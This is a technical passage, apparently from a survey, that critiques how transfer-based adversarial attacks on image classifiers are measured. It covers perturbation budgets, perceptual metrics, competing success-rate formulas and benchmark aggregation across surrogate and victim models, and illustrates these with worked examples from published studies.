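Equal L2 norms don't guarantee equal visibility either. Turning a black 14 × 14 pixel square white changes 588 values by 255 levels each, which gives an L2 norm of about 6,183, almost the same as A's. Anyone would notice the white square, whereas A can look like faint grain if its signs vary from pixel to pixel.

The L2 norm also depends on the pixel scale and the image size. On a scale of 0 to 1, A has an L2 norm of 24.3, while the same 16-level change to a 299 × 299 image has a norm of 32.5. Dividing by $\sqrt{N}$ removes the effect of image size and gives the root-mean-square change, which is 16 levels for A and 0.04 for B. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) uses this quantity and calls it distortion.

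### Budgets of 16/255, 8/255 and 4/255

Transfer studies on ImageNet commonly use a perturbation budget of 16/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to 6.3% of the full range. The smaller budgets of 8/255 and 4/255 allow 3.1% and 1.6%. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested PGD and 23 transfer attacks at 16/255 and 8/255. Halving the budget cut PGD's success on the DenseNet-121 network from 79.6% to 53.9%.

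Changing the perturbation budget can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. DI is an iterative attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, and CDA trains a separate network to generate perturbations. At 16/255, CDA has a higher success rate than DI on all four unprotected victim models, leading by 45 points on ViT, a vision transformer. At 8/255, CDA trails DI on all four, by 46 points on DenseNet-121. Zhao and colleagues describe their findings at the two budgets as consistent, which is true of the broad pattern but not of these two attacks.

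A large budget can push scores on an easy victim too close to 100% to separate the attacks. Five of the attacks score between 99.0% and 99.6% on DenseNet-121 at 16/255, but the same five range from 45.4% to 93.5% at 8/255. A small budget can leave scores on a hard victim close to the clean error rate. ViT mislabels 5.3% of the clean images, and PGD at 8/255 raises that only to 12.7%, so ordinary errors make up a large part of the score.

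A 4/255 budget is well above what white-box attacks on unprotected models need, since the largest change made by Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack was only about one level on average. Transfer attacks need much larger changes. Maho and colleagues compared about 45 possible surrogates on two example images. With the best surrogate for each image, DI needed a root-mean-square change of 5.62 levels on one and 6.94 on the other to fool the victim, so neither perturbation would fit a 4/255 budget. With a randomly chosen surrogate, the figures were 35.9 and 33.3, too large even for 16/255.

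Every score should therefore be reported with its perturbation budget. The published results for PubDef, a defence against transfer attacks, use a budget of 4/255, and Zhao and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with their own results at 16/255.

### Five measures of visibility

Perceptual metrics try to estimate how different two images look. Zhao and colleagues use five, of which the simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

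$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared change and 255 the highest pixel value. Higher means less distortion. PSNR carries the same information as the root-mean-square change, on a logarithmic scale. A perturbation that moves every value by the full 16 levels has a PSNR of 24.1 decibels, and each halving of the budget adds about 6.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure:

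$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance of the two images, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. Identical images score 1. The appendix by Zhao and colleagues prints a plus sign between the two brackets of the numerator, which must be a misprint, because identical images would not score 1 with a plus sign there.

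ΔE measures the colour difference between the original and adversarial images. The CIEDE2000 formula computes it at each pixel from the differences in lightness, chroma and hue, weighted to match human perception, and the evaluator averages the result over the image. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a neural network, here AlexNet, and averages the distance between their internal features at several layers. Lower values of either metric mean the images are more similar.

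Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images instead of individual pairs. The evaluator runs the clean and adversarial images through Inception v3, fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each collection, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu - \mu'\|_2^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma + \Sigma' - 2(\Sigma\Sigma')^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the clean features, $\mu'$ and $\Sigma'$ those of the adversarial ones, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Lower means closer.

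To rank attacks, a metric must at least change as noise increases. Petrov and Hospedales tried the Inception Score, which people normally use to judge image generators, on sets of images with steadily larger perturbations. They found no pattern in the scores and dropped the metric.

### Equal budgets, unequal visibility

The table shows some of Zhao and colleagues' results, with every attack's perturbation limited to 16/255. RFA takes its gradients from an adversarially trained surrogate. MI is the momentum attack MI-FGSM.

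| Attack | PSNR (higher is closer) | SSIM (higher) | ΔE (lower) | LPIPS (lower) | FID (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.662 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| DI | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.666 | 0.176 | 66.1 |
| MI | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.901 | 0.290 | 47.6 |
| RFA | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.906 | 0.226 | 60.3 |
| CDA | 24.2 | 0.605 | 1.022 | 0.337 | 1,098.6 |

Part of the spread comes from the attacks using different amounts of the budget. Converting PSNR back to a root-mean-square (RMS) change gives about 10.0 levels for PGD, 14.6 for MI and 15.7 for CDA, out of a possible 16. Momentum pushes more pixels to the limit, so when MI transfers better than PGD at the same 16/255 budget, its RMS change is also nearly 50% larger.

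RFA alters the image slightly more than MI does, yet has the best SSIM of all 24 attacks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to smooth perturbations that leave the structure of the image largely intact. The two attacks are practically equal on ΔE, so which one counts as less visible depends on the metric.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that stealth may conflict with transfer, since almost every transfer attack scores worse than PGD on their metrics. This is fair as a tendency, but the loss of stealth can be very small. DI differs from PGD by 0.001 on SSIM and LPIPS, and its success rate on DenseNet-121 is about 19 points higher.

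The same team ran a user study to check the metrics against human judgement. They attacked ten original images with all 24 methods. Pairing every attack with every other gives 276 combinations per image, and pairing each with itself adds 24, for a total of 3,000 pairs across the ten images. Ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples judged whether the left or right image in a pair had higher visual quality, or whether the two were similar. They rated images from generative attacks, such as CDA, the worst, which agrees with most of the metrics.

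The study supports that broad finding but not a detailed ranking of the attacks. It covers ten photographs, and the judges knew what adversarial noise looks like. They compared altered images with each other rather than with the original, so their answers show which of two images looked better, but not whether an unsuspecting viewer would have noticed anything. Zhao and colleagues do not state whether each judge saw all 3,000 pairs. If the judges divided the pairs between them, any two attacks were compared only ten times. If those two attacks produced images of equal quality and no judge answered "similar", a split of 7 to 3 or wider would still occur by chance about a third of the time.

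Software may also recognise a perturbation that people overlook. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to identify which of 24 attacks had produced an image, using 400 images from each attack. On new images, it was right 60.4% of the time, compared with 4.2% for random guessing, and it recognised the generative attacks perfectly.

### Equalising attacks by clipping

Petrov and Hospedales made an early attempt to separate the quality of a perturbation from its size. They argued that attacks naturally produce changes of very different magnitudes, so any single threshold suits some better than others. They let each attack run far beyond a normal budget and then trimmed the results to a common limit.

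They gathered just under 500 images from five ImageNet classes, using only images that five standard networks all classified correctly with at least 98% confidence. They ran three attacks on each network and on two ensembles that averaged several networks' predictions: FGSM at ε = 100, I-FGSM for 100 steps of one level, and Carlini–Wagner with a high confidence setting. They then clipped every change to a maximum of 5, 10 and so on up to 150 levels, rounded the pixels to whole numbers, and tested the images on all seven classifiers. The average success rates below are for the strongest surrogate they found for each attack.

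| Largest change after clipping | FGSM | I-FGSM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 levels | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| 20 levels | 63% | 70% | 62% |
| 40 levels | 77% | 86% | 77% |
| 70 levels | 90% | 89% | 88% |

The three attacks tie at 10 levels, I-FGSM leads at 20 and 40, and all three are close again by 70. These averages overstate transfer because they include the surrogate. For FGSM, the strongest surrogate was an ensemble of VGG16 and VGG19. That ensemble and its two members are three of the seven classifiers, so they alone could contribute up to 43 percentage points to the average.

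Clipping also affects attacks differently, so a poor score after clipping can come from the clipping itself. Reducing an FGSM image from 100 levels to 10 gives exactly the image that FGSM would have produced with a budget of 10. I-FGSM computed most of its gradients at points far outside the smaller budget, so its clipped image may be weaker than one built within that budget. Clipping also distorts the relative sizes of the changes made by the Carlini–Wagner attack, turning changes of +40, +12 and −3 levels into +10, +10 and −3.

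Perturbations with the same L∞ limit can differ in visibility, so Petrov and Hospedales also plotted their results against the average SSIM at each clipping range. The two sets of plots agreed, but the SSIM plots showed the differences between attacks more clearly. Petrov and Hospedales attributed the agreement to all three attacks spreading their changes over the whole image, and expected larger disagreements for attacks that alter a single pixel or a small region.

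### Plotting transfer against distortion

Another way to account for size is to measure how much distortion each transferred perturbation needs to fool the victim. Maho and colleagues motivate this with the case of a robust surrogate and a weak victim. Fooling the surrogate takes a change large enough to fool almost any weaker model, so the transfer rate is high even if the direction of the change suits the victim poorly. Zhao and colleagues' results for RFA illustrate the risk. RFA's surrogate had been hardened against changes of up to 8/255, and its success on DenseNet-121 drops from 77.7% at 16/255 to 22.7% at 8/255, a much steeper fall than PGD's.

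Maho and colleagues keep only the direction of each image's perturbation and scale it to find the smallest distortion that changes the victim's label. They then plot the share of images fooled against that distortion, which gives a curve for transfer similar to the success-against-budget curve for white-box attacks. For reference, they also plot curves for white-box attacks on the victim itself and for black-box attacks that send the victim 2,000 queries per image and observe only the labels.

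Where the transfer curve lies between the references gives a score, which reduces to a comparison of mean distortions:

$$T = \frac{\bar d_{\text{black-box}} - \bar d_{\text{transfer}}}{\bar d_{\text{black-box}} - \bar d_{\text{white-box}}}.$$

If the white-box mean is 1 level and the black-box mean is 9, a transfer attack that needs 5 levels scores 0.5. An attack that needs 17 levels does worse than the black-box mean, so its score is negative (−1).

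The experiment used 48 ImageNet networks, one of them adversarially trained, and 100 images that all 48 classified correctly. It excluded surrogates of the same design as the victim. On one victim, CoaT-Lite Small, the white-box attacks reached 50% success at a distortion of 0.19 levels and the black-box attacks at 9.7. With a random surrogate, DI had a nearly 50% chance of doing worse than the black-box attacks. Across all victims, its average score was −0.16 with a random surrogate and 0.52 with the best surrogate for each image.

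Choosing a surrogate by success rate alone worked no better for DI than choosing one at random. The surrogate whose images most often fooled the attacker's other models gave a score of −0.21, while the one whose images needed the least distortion to fool those models gave 0.38. FiT, a selection method that also sends the victim 200 ordinary images to see which surrogate resembles it, raised the score to 0.40.

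Attack rankings also depended on distortion. Older white-box attacks such as DeepFool beat DI on images where a small change was enough, but DI did much better on images that needed a larger one. Testing at a single budget would show only one of these rankings.

Finding the smallest working distortion takes a few queries to the victim, which a pure transfer attacker cannot send, and Maho and colleagues acknowledge that their definition measures transfer in the best case. An attack with a negative score can still be useful to someone who cannot make the 2,000 queries that the black-box reference requires. The full curve is safer to read than the score, because the mean is sensitive to extremes. One of the two printed images needed a distortion of 128.7 levels with its worst surrogate, enough to destroy the picture. In the example above, if one of the 100 images needed 128.7 levels instead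 of 5, the score would fall from 0.5 to about 0.35.

### When an attack fools the metric

The most serious objection to LPIPS and FID is that they may partly measure the attack's success, because both depend on neural networks trained in the standard way, and adversarial examples are designed to fool such networks.

CDA's FID at 16/255 is more than 30 times that of PGD, while its LPIPS is less than twice as high. FID uses Inception v3, which is also one of the victim models, and CDA fools it on 97.8% of the images. Zhao and colleagues note that almost all CDA images are labelled "harp", which suggests that their features have moved towards one class. At 8/255, CDA fools Inception v3 on only 34.4% of the images. Its LPIPS falls by a factor of about 3, but its FID falls by a factor of more than 14, to 75.6.

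Two other attacks in the same experiment support the same conclusion. FIA disrupts the features on which the surrogate relies most, and AA pushes an image's features towards those of another image. Their PSNRs are nearly equal, and FIA looks slightly less visible on both ΔE and LPIPS. Yet FIA's FID is 139.5, while AA's is 71.3. FIA fools Inception v3 on 88.4% of images and AA on 43.5%, which probably explains the gap in FID better than any visible difference does.

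An attacker can deliberately manipulate LPIPS by adding it to the attack's loss as a penalty, since its gradient is as easy to compute as that of a classifier's loss. A low LPIPS then shows that AlexNet's features barely changed, but a person might still notice the perturbation. Metrics that don't use a network also have weaknesses. PSNR is about 24.1 for both the white square from the earlier example and the faint 16-level change. Petrov and Hospedales point out that SSIM works poorly on attacks that rotate or rescale the image.

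Using more metrics does not fully solve the problem, because matching two attacks on a list of distances does not make them interchangeable. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, measured 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 images with 12 distance metrics, hoping to find groups of attacks similar enough for one to represent the rest. Two attacks that search along the decision boundary were grouped together on both networks tested. FGSM and its iterative version formed a clear group on one network but were separated on the other, and most attacks fell into no stable group.

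An evaluator should report the norm, budget, pixel scale and image size, along with the root-mean-square change that each attack actually made. Reporting success rates at two or more budgets shows whether the ranking of attacks reverses as the budget changes. If the comparison includes a learned metric, its network should not be one of the victim models or part of any attack's objective, and the evaluator should also report a metric that doesn't use a network. Printing examples beside their originals lets readers judge how visible the changes are. A claim that people cannot see the changes needs a test in which people compare altered images with clean ones.

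### Inputs that are not images

For many other kinds of data, such as loan applications and program files, the altered input has to remain valid, meaning that it could exist and still serves the attacker's purpose. It doesn't have to look unchanged, because people don't compare it with the original by eye.

An L∞ limit on raw values, as used for pixels, makes little sense for tabular records, because a change of 16 is trivial for an annual income in euros and enormous for an age in years. Dividing each field by its normal spread helps with scale, but the altered record can still be invalid. In a loan application, for example, the number of children must be a whole number, and the monthly repayment has to agree with the amount and length of the loan. The applicant also has no control over some fields, such as date of birth.

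Changing one byte of a malware program by one can break it. On common PC processors, the byte 116 can begin an instruction that jumps if two values are equal, and 117 one that jumps if they are not. Changing 116 to 117 reverses the condition for the jump and may stop the program from working. But appending thousands of bytes to a Windows program file usually leaves its behaviour intact.

The success rate for such data should count only inputs that are both misclassified and valid. Suppose attack X causes 90 of 100 records to be misclassified, and 36 of those 90 are valid, while attack Y causes 60 to be misclassified, and 57 of those are valid. X's ordinary success rate is 30 points higher, but counting only valid records puts Y ahead by 21 points. For tables, evaluators can check each record against a list of rules. For malware, they need to run the original and altered files in an isolated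 environment and confirm that the harmful behaviour is still there. The size of the change still matters, but the number of altered fields, or the effort or money an attacker needs to alter them, describes it better than a norm.

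## Scoring transfer to other models

Once the attacks have produced images with comparable perturbations, the evaluator passes those images to a victim model and counts the wrong labels. Researchers divide that count by different totals, and their choice can determine which attack ranks first. An evaluator who tests several surrogates and victims also has to combine the results, and the method used can change the ranking too.

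### Four formulas for untargeted attacks

Let $f_s$ be the surrogate, $f_v$ the victim, $x_i$ a clean image with true label $y_i$, and $x_i'$ its adversarial version. The simplest score is the share of all $N$ adversarial images that the victim mislabels:

$$S_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[f_v(x_i') \ne y_i].$$

Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use this formula. It includes natural errors, meaning images that the victim mislabels even without an attack. To remove them, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the victim labelled correctly beforehand:

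$$S_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f_v(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f_v(x_i') \ne y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f_v(x_i) = y_i]}.$$

The paper compares detectors that differ in accuracy on clean images. Under the simpler formula, the least accurate detector could look the most vulnerable even if the attacks did nothing.

The fooling rate instead counts only images that fooled the surrogate. If $P$ adversarial images fool the surrogate and $Q$ of those also fool the victim, then

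$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{Q}{P}.$$

Gu and colleagues call this the most popular measure of transfer.

Other evaluators report the victim's accuracy on the adversarial images, which equals $1 - S_{\text{all}}$, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) chose accuracy in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* because it makes adding victims easier. They argue that a reasonable success rate often requires images that all the victims label correctly before the attack, so each new victim could require selecting a new set of images.

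Accuracy under attack also reflects mistakes the model makes on clean images, unless someone has removed those images beforehand. *Defense That Attacks* measures accuracy on 2,000 images sampled uniformly from ImageNet's validation set. Suppose two victim models have clean accuracies of 80% and 65% on such a sample, and both fall to 60% under attack. The attack lowered accuracy by 20 points for the first model and 5 for the second, but readers can see this difference only if the paper also reports the clean accuracies.

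Readers cannot infer a score's formula from its name. *SAIPAS* (2025), which attacks radar image classifiers, uses "fooling rate" for the success rate among images that the tested model had labelled correctly. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, use "fooling ratio" as another name for the ordinary success rate. Gu and colleagues define the fooling rate as $Q/P$ in their section on evaluation, but as the percentage of images that the target model misclassifies in their list of terms.

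### One set of results, two winners

Suppose a surrogate labels 1,000 clean images correctly, and a victim mislabels 50 of them. Two attacks then produce these invented results.

| Number of images | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the surrogate ($P$) | 800 | 1,000 |
| Mislabelled by the victim after the attack | 430 | 460 |
| Mislabelled by both models after the attack ($Q$) | 400 | 460 |
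| Mislabelled by the victim both before and after | 45 | 45 |

The four formulas give the following scores.

| Score | Attack A | Attack B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success over all images | 430/1,000 = 43.0% | 460/1,000 = 46.0% | B |
| Success over images the victim had right | 385/950 = 40.5% | 415/950 = 43.7% | B |
| Fooling rate | 400/800 = 50.0% | 460/1,000 = 46.0% | A |
| Victim accuracy (lower is stronger) | 57.0% | 54.0% | B |

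Attack A has the higher fooling rate because its rate excludes the 200 images on which it failed to fool the surrogate. Those images are probably harder to attack, since the victim mislabels only 30 of them (15%). Attack B fooled the surrogate on all 1,000 images, so its rate includes the harder ones.

A fair comparison on this measure would require scoring B on the same 800 images as A. The totals above do not determine B's score on those images. If B fools the victim on fewer than 60 of the other 200 images, it fools the victim on more than 400 of the 800 and overtakes A.

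The fooling rate is useful in practice because, as Kurakin and colleagues explain, it equals the victim's error rate when an attacker first tests each image on the surrogate and discards the failures. An attacker using A would send 800 images and get 400 errors (50%), while one using B would send 1,000 and get 460 (46%). A is better if every submission risks detection. An attacker who needs one particular image mislabelled cannot discard it, so B is better if that image is typical of the set, with a 46% chance of success against 43% for A.

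*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defends a conditional rate on different grounds. It defines transfer as the probability that the victim fails, given that both models labelled the clean image correctly and the attack fooled the surrogate. The paper argues that a joint probability would not isolate transfer, because it would also depend on both models' accuracy and on the attack's performance against the surrogate. But under the conditional definition, each attack's results on the surrogate determine which images count towards its score. In the example, B scores 43.7% by this definition and A scores between 47.0% and 49.4%, depending on how many of the victim's natural errors are among A's 800 images. A therefore keeps its advantage even when natural errors are excluded.

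When an attack fools the surrogate almost every time, the fooling rate and the success rate over all images are nearly equal. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 images, and I-FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate on 996 of them and VGG-16 on 365. At least 361 images must have fooled both models, so the fooling rate is between 36.2% and 36.6% of those 996. FGSM fooled the surrogate on only 492 images and VGG-16 on 546. Anywhere from 38 to 492 images could have fooled both, so its fooling rate could be between 7.7% and 100% of the 492. The published table therefore doesn't show which attack has the higher fooling rate.

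A paper may define the fooling rate as $Q/P$ but report a different quantity. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gives that definition and tests attacks on 5,000 images. One attack, IR, discourages different parts of a perturbation from depending on one another. It fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate on 92.84% of the images, so $P$ is 4,642. The paper reports a fooling rate of 66.34% on VGG-16. No whole number divided by 4,642 rounds to that figure, but 3,317 divided by 5,000 equals it exactly. The reported rates therefore appear to be shares of all 5,000 images.

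The difference between the formulas could change a ranking. In the table, IR scores 9.54% and DI 9.80% on DeiT-S, a vision transformer. DI fooled the surrogate on every image, so its score is the same under both formulas. If all 477 images on which IR fooled DeiT-S also fooled the surrogate, IR's true fooling rate would be 10.3%, higher than DI's.

### Natural errors in a published table

Zhao and colleagues selected 5,000 images that four convolutional networks all labelled correctly, then tested ViT, which was not used in the selection, on the same images. ViT's clean accuracy on them is 94.7%, so every ViT score includes 265 errors that the model makes without any attack. The convolutional networks' scores include no such errors.

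If a victim has a natural error rate $e$ and all its natural errors persist after the attack, the two success rates are related by

$$S_{\text{correct}} = \frac{S_{\text{all}} - e}{1 - e}.$$

The table applies this correction to some of the ViT results at 16/255.

| Attack | Success over all images | Estimated success over images ViT had right |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 21.2% | 16.8% |
| AA | 26.1% | 22.0% |
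| DI | 36.9% | 33.4% |
| CDA | 82.1% | 81.1% |

The correction lowers PGD's score by 4.4 points but CDA's by only 1.0, because a strong attack would have fooled most of the naturally mislabelled images anyway. Natural errors therefore make weak attacks look closer to strong ones. They cannot reverse the order of two attacks on the same victim if every naturally mislabelled image stays mislabelled under both attacks. However, a perturbation can accidentally restore the correct label, as happened with five images under each attack in the A and B example.

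Uncorrected scores distort comparisons between victim models more. PGD's 21.2% on ViT is nearly half its 43.6% on Inception v3, but after the correction its ViT score is less than two-fifths of its Inception v3 score.

Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, uses a different set of labels from ImageNet, so Zhao and colleagues counted an attack on it as successful if the service's top label changed. Under this rule, the service has a clean accuracy of 100% by definition. A change from one correct label to another, such as from "dog" to "puppy", also counts as a success. They therefore caution that the service's scores are not directly comparable with those of the other victims.

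### Targeted success

For a targeted attack, let $t_i$ be the label chosen for image $i$. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives the success rate over all images as

$$S_{\text{targeted}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[f_v(x_i') = t_i].$$

Natural errors hardly affect this score if the chosen labels are random. Each ImageNet image has 999 wrong labels, so a victim's natural error would match a randomly chosen one about once in a thousand cases. In the earlier example, the victim's 50 natural errors would add only 0.05 images to the count on average.

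Targeted attacks also have a conditional version of the score. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports a targeted transfer rate: of the images that the surrogate gives the chosen label, the share that the victim also gives that label. It also reports an untargeted transfer rate for the same attacks, which counts any wrong label from the victim. Suppose the surrogate gives 900 of 1,000 images their chosen labels. If the victim mislabels 270 of those 900, including 18 with the chosen label, the untargeted transfer rate is 30% and the targeted rate is 2%.

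It is reasonable to score a targeted attack by the easier standard, which counts any wrong label as a success, when comparing it with untargeted attacks. Zhao and colleagues did this with TTP, an attack that trains a generator for each chosen class. TTP's 97.1% on DenseNet-121 is the share of images given any wrong label, so it doesn't show that the model usually gave the chosen one.

### How far the true label falls

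A success rate shows only whether the true label is no longer ranked first. Zhang and colleagues use the interest class rank (ICR) to measure how far it has dropped. In an untargeted attack, the interest class is the true label, so a higher rank number means a stronger attack. In a targeted attack, it is the label the attacker chose, and the best result is rank 1.

The rank also shows whether an attack succeeds at any stricter standard. An untargeted attack succeeds at level $k$ if the true label falls outside the victim's top $k$ labels. With a rank of 20, the attack succeeds at $k = 10$ and fails at $k = 30$. Zhang and colleagues say in one place that a rank equal to $k$ is enough, but that cannot be right, because every image would then count as a success at $k = 1$ without any attack.

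One experiment used I-FGSM on 1,000 images with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255. After 20 steps of 1/255, the true label's average rank on the victims was only about 15 out of 1,000 labels, and a larger step size pushed it down to about 40. The true label was therefore often still near the top, even though it no longer ranked first. Attacks that pushed it further down on the surrogate also tended to push it further down on the victims, so aggressiveness and transferability can increase together, even though white-box success rates are a poor guide to transfer.

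An average rank can be misleading on its own. Suppose one attack leaves the true label in first place on nine of ten images and drops it to 400th on the tenth. Its average rank is 40.9 and its success rate is 10%. Another attack that drops the true label to fifth place on all ten images has an average rank of 5 and a success rate of 100%. Success rates at several values of $k$ would show the difference.

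### Comparing changes in the models' outputs

Gu and colleagues describe two further measures, α1 and α2, from *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability* (2020). That paper investigates whether models that share adversarial examples also learn features that are useful for each other's tasks, so α1 and α2 describe pairs of models more than they rank attacks. Both use a model's full output instead of its top label.

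For one image, α1 compares a transferred perturbation with one built directly on the victim:

$$\alpha_1(x) = \frac{\ell\big(f_v(x),\, f_v(x + \delta_s)\big)}{\ell\big(f_v(x),\, f_v(x + \delta_v)\big)}.$$

Here $\delta_s$ is the perturbation built on the surrogate, $\delta_v$ is the one built on the victim with the same budget, and $\ell$ measures the difference between two outputs. If the transferred perturbation changes the victim's output by 2 units and the direct attack changes it by 8, α1 is 0.25. Natural errors do not matter because the comparison starts from the victim's own output, not the true label.

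The formula for α1 measures how much the output changes, although Gu and colleagues repeat the original description of it as how often an attack transfers. α1 can be well above zero even when no label has changed. It also depends on the direct attack, since a weak one makes the denominator smaller and so raises α1, which makes the transferred attack look better.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* uses a similar adjustment for defended models, reporting both the ordinary transfer rate and one normalised for how well the victim resists a white-box attack. The adjustment makes little difference on unprotected models, where white-box success is usually close to 100%.

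The other measure, α2, examines whether the two models' outputs change in related directions. Let $\hat\Delta_s(x)$ be the change in the surrogate's output when $\delta_s$ is added, scaled to length 1, and let $\hat\Delta_v(x)$ be the same for the victim. Then

$$\alpha_2 = \Big\|\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat\Delta_s(x)\, \hat\Delta_v(x)^{\top}\big] \Big\|_F ,$$

where the expectation is the average over images, and the Frobenius norm outside it is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Each image contributes a matrix that records which direction in the victim's output accompanies which direction in the surrogate's. If the pairing is the same for every image, the matrices reinforce one another and α2 is 1. If the victim's output moves one way for half of the images and the opposite way for the rest, while the surrogate's always moves the same way, they cancel and α2 is 0.

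α2 can be low even when the models agree. Suppose the surrogate and victim are identical, and the attack pushes their outputs in $K$ perpendicular directions equally often. The measure is then $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.71 for two directions and 0.10 for a hundred. An attack that drives every image towards the same wrong class therefore has an advantage over one that produces varied errors. The formula also scales every change to length 1, so a change too small to affect any label counts as much as a large one.

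### The surrogate-by-victim matrix

An evaluator with several surrogates and victims can arrange the scores of one attack in a matrix, with a row for each surrogate and a column for each victim. When the same model is both surrogate and victim, the entry is a white-box score and should be left out of any transfer average.

Li and colleagues built such matrices for TA-Bench, a benchmark in which ten networks each serve as surrogate and victim. They used 5,000 images that all the victims labelled correctly and a budget of 8/255. The table below shows two surrogates' rows as columns. The attack is SGM, which gives more weight to gradients flowing through a network's skip connections. The figures are victim accuracies, so lower means a stronger attack.

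| Victim | ResNet-50 surrogate | ViT-B surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 30.00% |
| VGG-19 | 2.72% | 28.32% |
| Inception v3 | 7.92% | 36.40% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 29.42% | 37.24% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.52% | 33.66% |
| ViT-B | 48.32% | – |
| DeiT-B | 47.64% | 28.76% |
| BEiT-B | 36.82% | 15.60% |
| Swin-B | 47.66% | 23.26% |
| Mixer-B | 38.70% | 25.92% |
| Average | 31.97% | 28.80% |

ViT-B is the better surrogate by 3.2 points of average accuracy, but the two averages differ in one victim. The ResNet-50 average includes ViT-B, the victim that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fool least often, where the ViT-B average has ResNet-50. Over the eight victims that both averages share, accuracy is 29.9% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 28.6% with ViT-B, a lead of only 1.3 points.

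The small average difference also masks large differences on individual models, in both directions. On VGG-19, images built on ResNet-50 reduce accuracy to 2.72%, while those built on ViT-B reduce it to 28.32%. On Swin-B, images built on ViT-B are the stronger attack by 24 points. An attacker who knew roughly what kind of network the target was would do better to use the results for individual models than the average.

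The deepfake study analyzes the matrix one victim at a time. For each detector, it models one attacker who can use any other detector as a surrogate, and another who cannot use a surrogate with the victim's exact backbone (the network that extracts its features). It calls these protocols oracles, which fits if the attacker has to know in advance which surrogate will work.

### Average, best and worst surrogates

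TA-Bench reduces each matrix to a few numbers. For surrogate $s$, the average accuracy $\mathrm{AA}(s)$ is the mean over all victims other than $s$. Three further figures summarise an attack over a set $\mathcal{S}$ of surrogates:

$$\mathrm{AAA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{AA}(s), \qquad \mathrm{WAA} = \max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{AA}(s), \qquad \mathrm{BAA} = \min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{AA}(s).$$

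"Worst" and "best" are from the attacker's point of view, so the worst average accuracy (WAA) is the highest figure and the best average accuracy (BAA) is the lowest. The benchmark's baseline, which combines several input transformations with a form of momentum, has an AAA of 42.42%. Its best surrogate is ViT-B, at 32.74%, and its worst is Inception v3, at 58.62%. The same attack would therefore look much stronger to an evaluator who tested only ViT-B as the surrogate than to one who tested only Inception v3.

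The attack with the best AAA is not always the best one for a given surrogate. NAA and FIA both disrupt the surrogate's most important features. When Li and colleagues ran the attacks with plain I-FGSM steps, NAA had the lowest AAA of the gradient-based methods, at 72.65%, compared with 80.07% for FIA. But FIA did better than NAA on the ResNet-50 and VGG-19 surrogates, so it is the better choice of the two for someone restricted to ResNet-50.

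BAA describes an attacker who happens to use the best surrogate. LinBP treats some of the surrogate's non-linear layers as linear when it computes gradients. Combined with the baseline's transformations, it reduces average accuracy to 18.81% when the surrogate is ConvNeXt-B but leaves it at 90.10% when the surrogate is EfficientNetV2-M. An attacker could try to find a good surrogate by testing on other models beforehand, but BAA is optimistic because it uses the surrogate that does best on the victims themselves.

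WAA avoids that problem but depends on which surrogates an attack can use. PNA, which skips the gradients of a transformer's attention mechanism, has the lowest WAA in the comparison, at 31.50%. It runs on only four of the ten surrogates, all transformers, which excludes Inception v3. The baseline's WAA over the same four is 45.24%, so PNA's advantage is about 14 points, rather than the 27-point gap between the published figures.

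### Fooling one pooled model, most models or all of them

Yu and colleagues start from individual images and score how each one fares against 18 victims. Their benchmark combines the results in three ways:

- It pools the victims into a single model by averaging their outputs and gives the share of images that fool it.
- It counts how many of the 18 victims each image fools and averages the counts.
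- It gives the share of images that fool all 18.

The table shows their results for images built on ResNet-50 at 16/255.

| Attack | Fool the pooled model | Average number of models fooled | Fool all 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2.68% | 4.22 | 0.10% |
| MI | 8.60% | 6.51 | 0.38% |
| IR | 11.16% | 6.27 | 0.54% |
| DI | 14.24% | 7.01 | 0.68% |
| LinBP | 13.44% | 8.29 | 0.52% |
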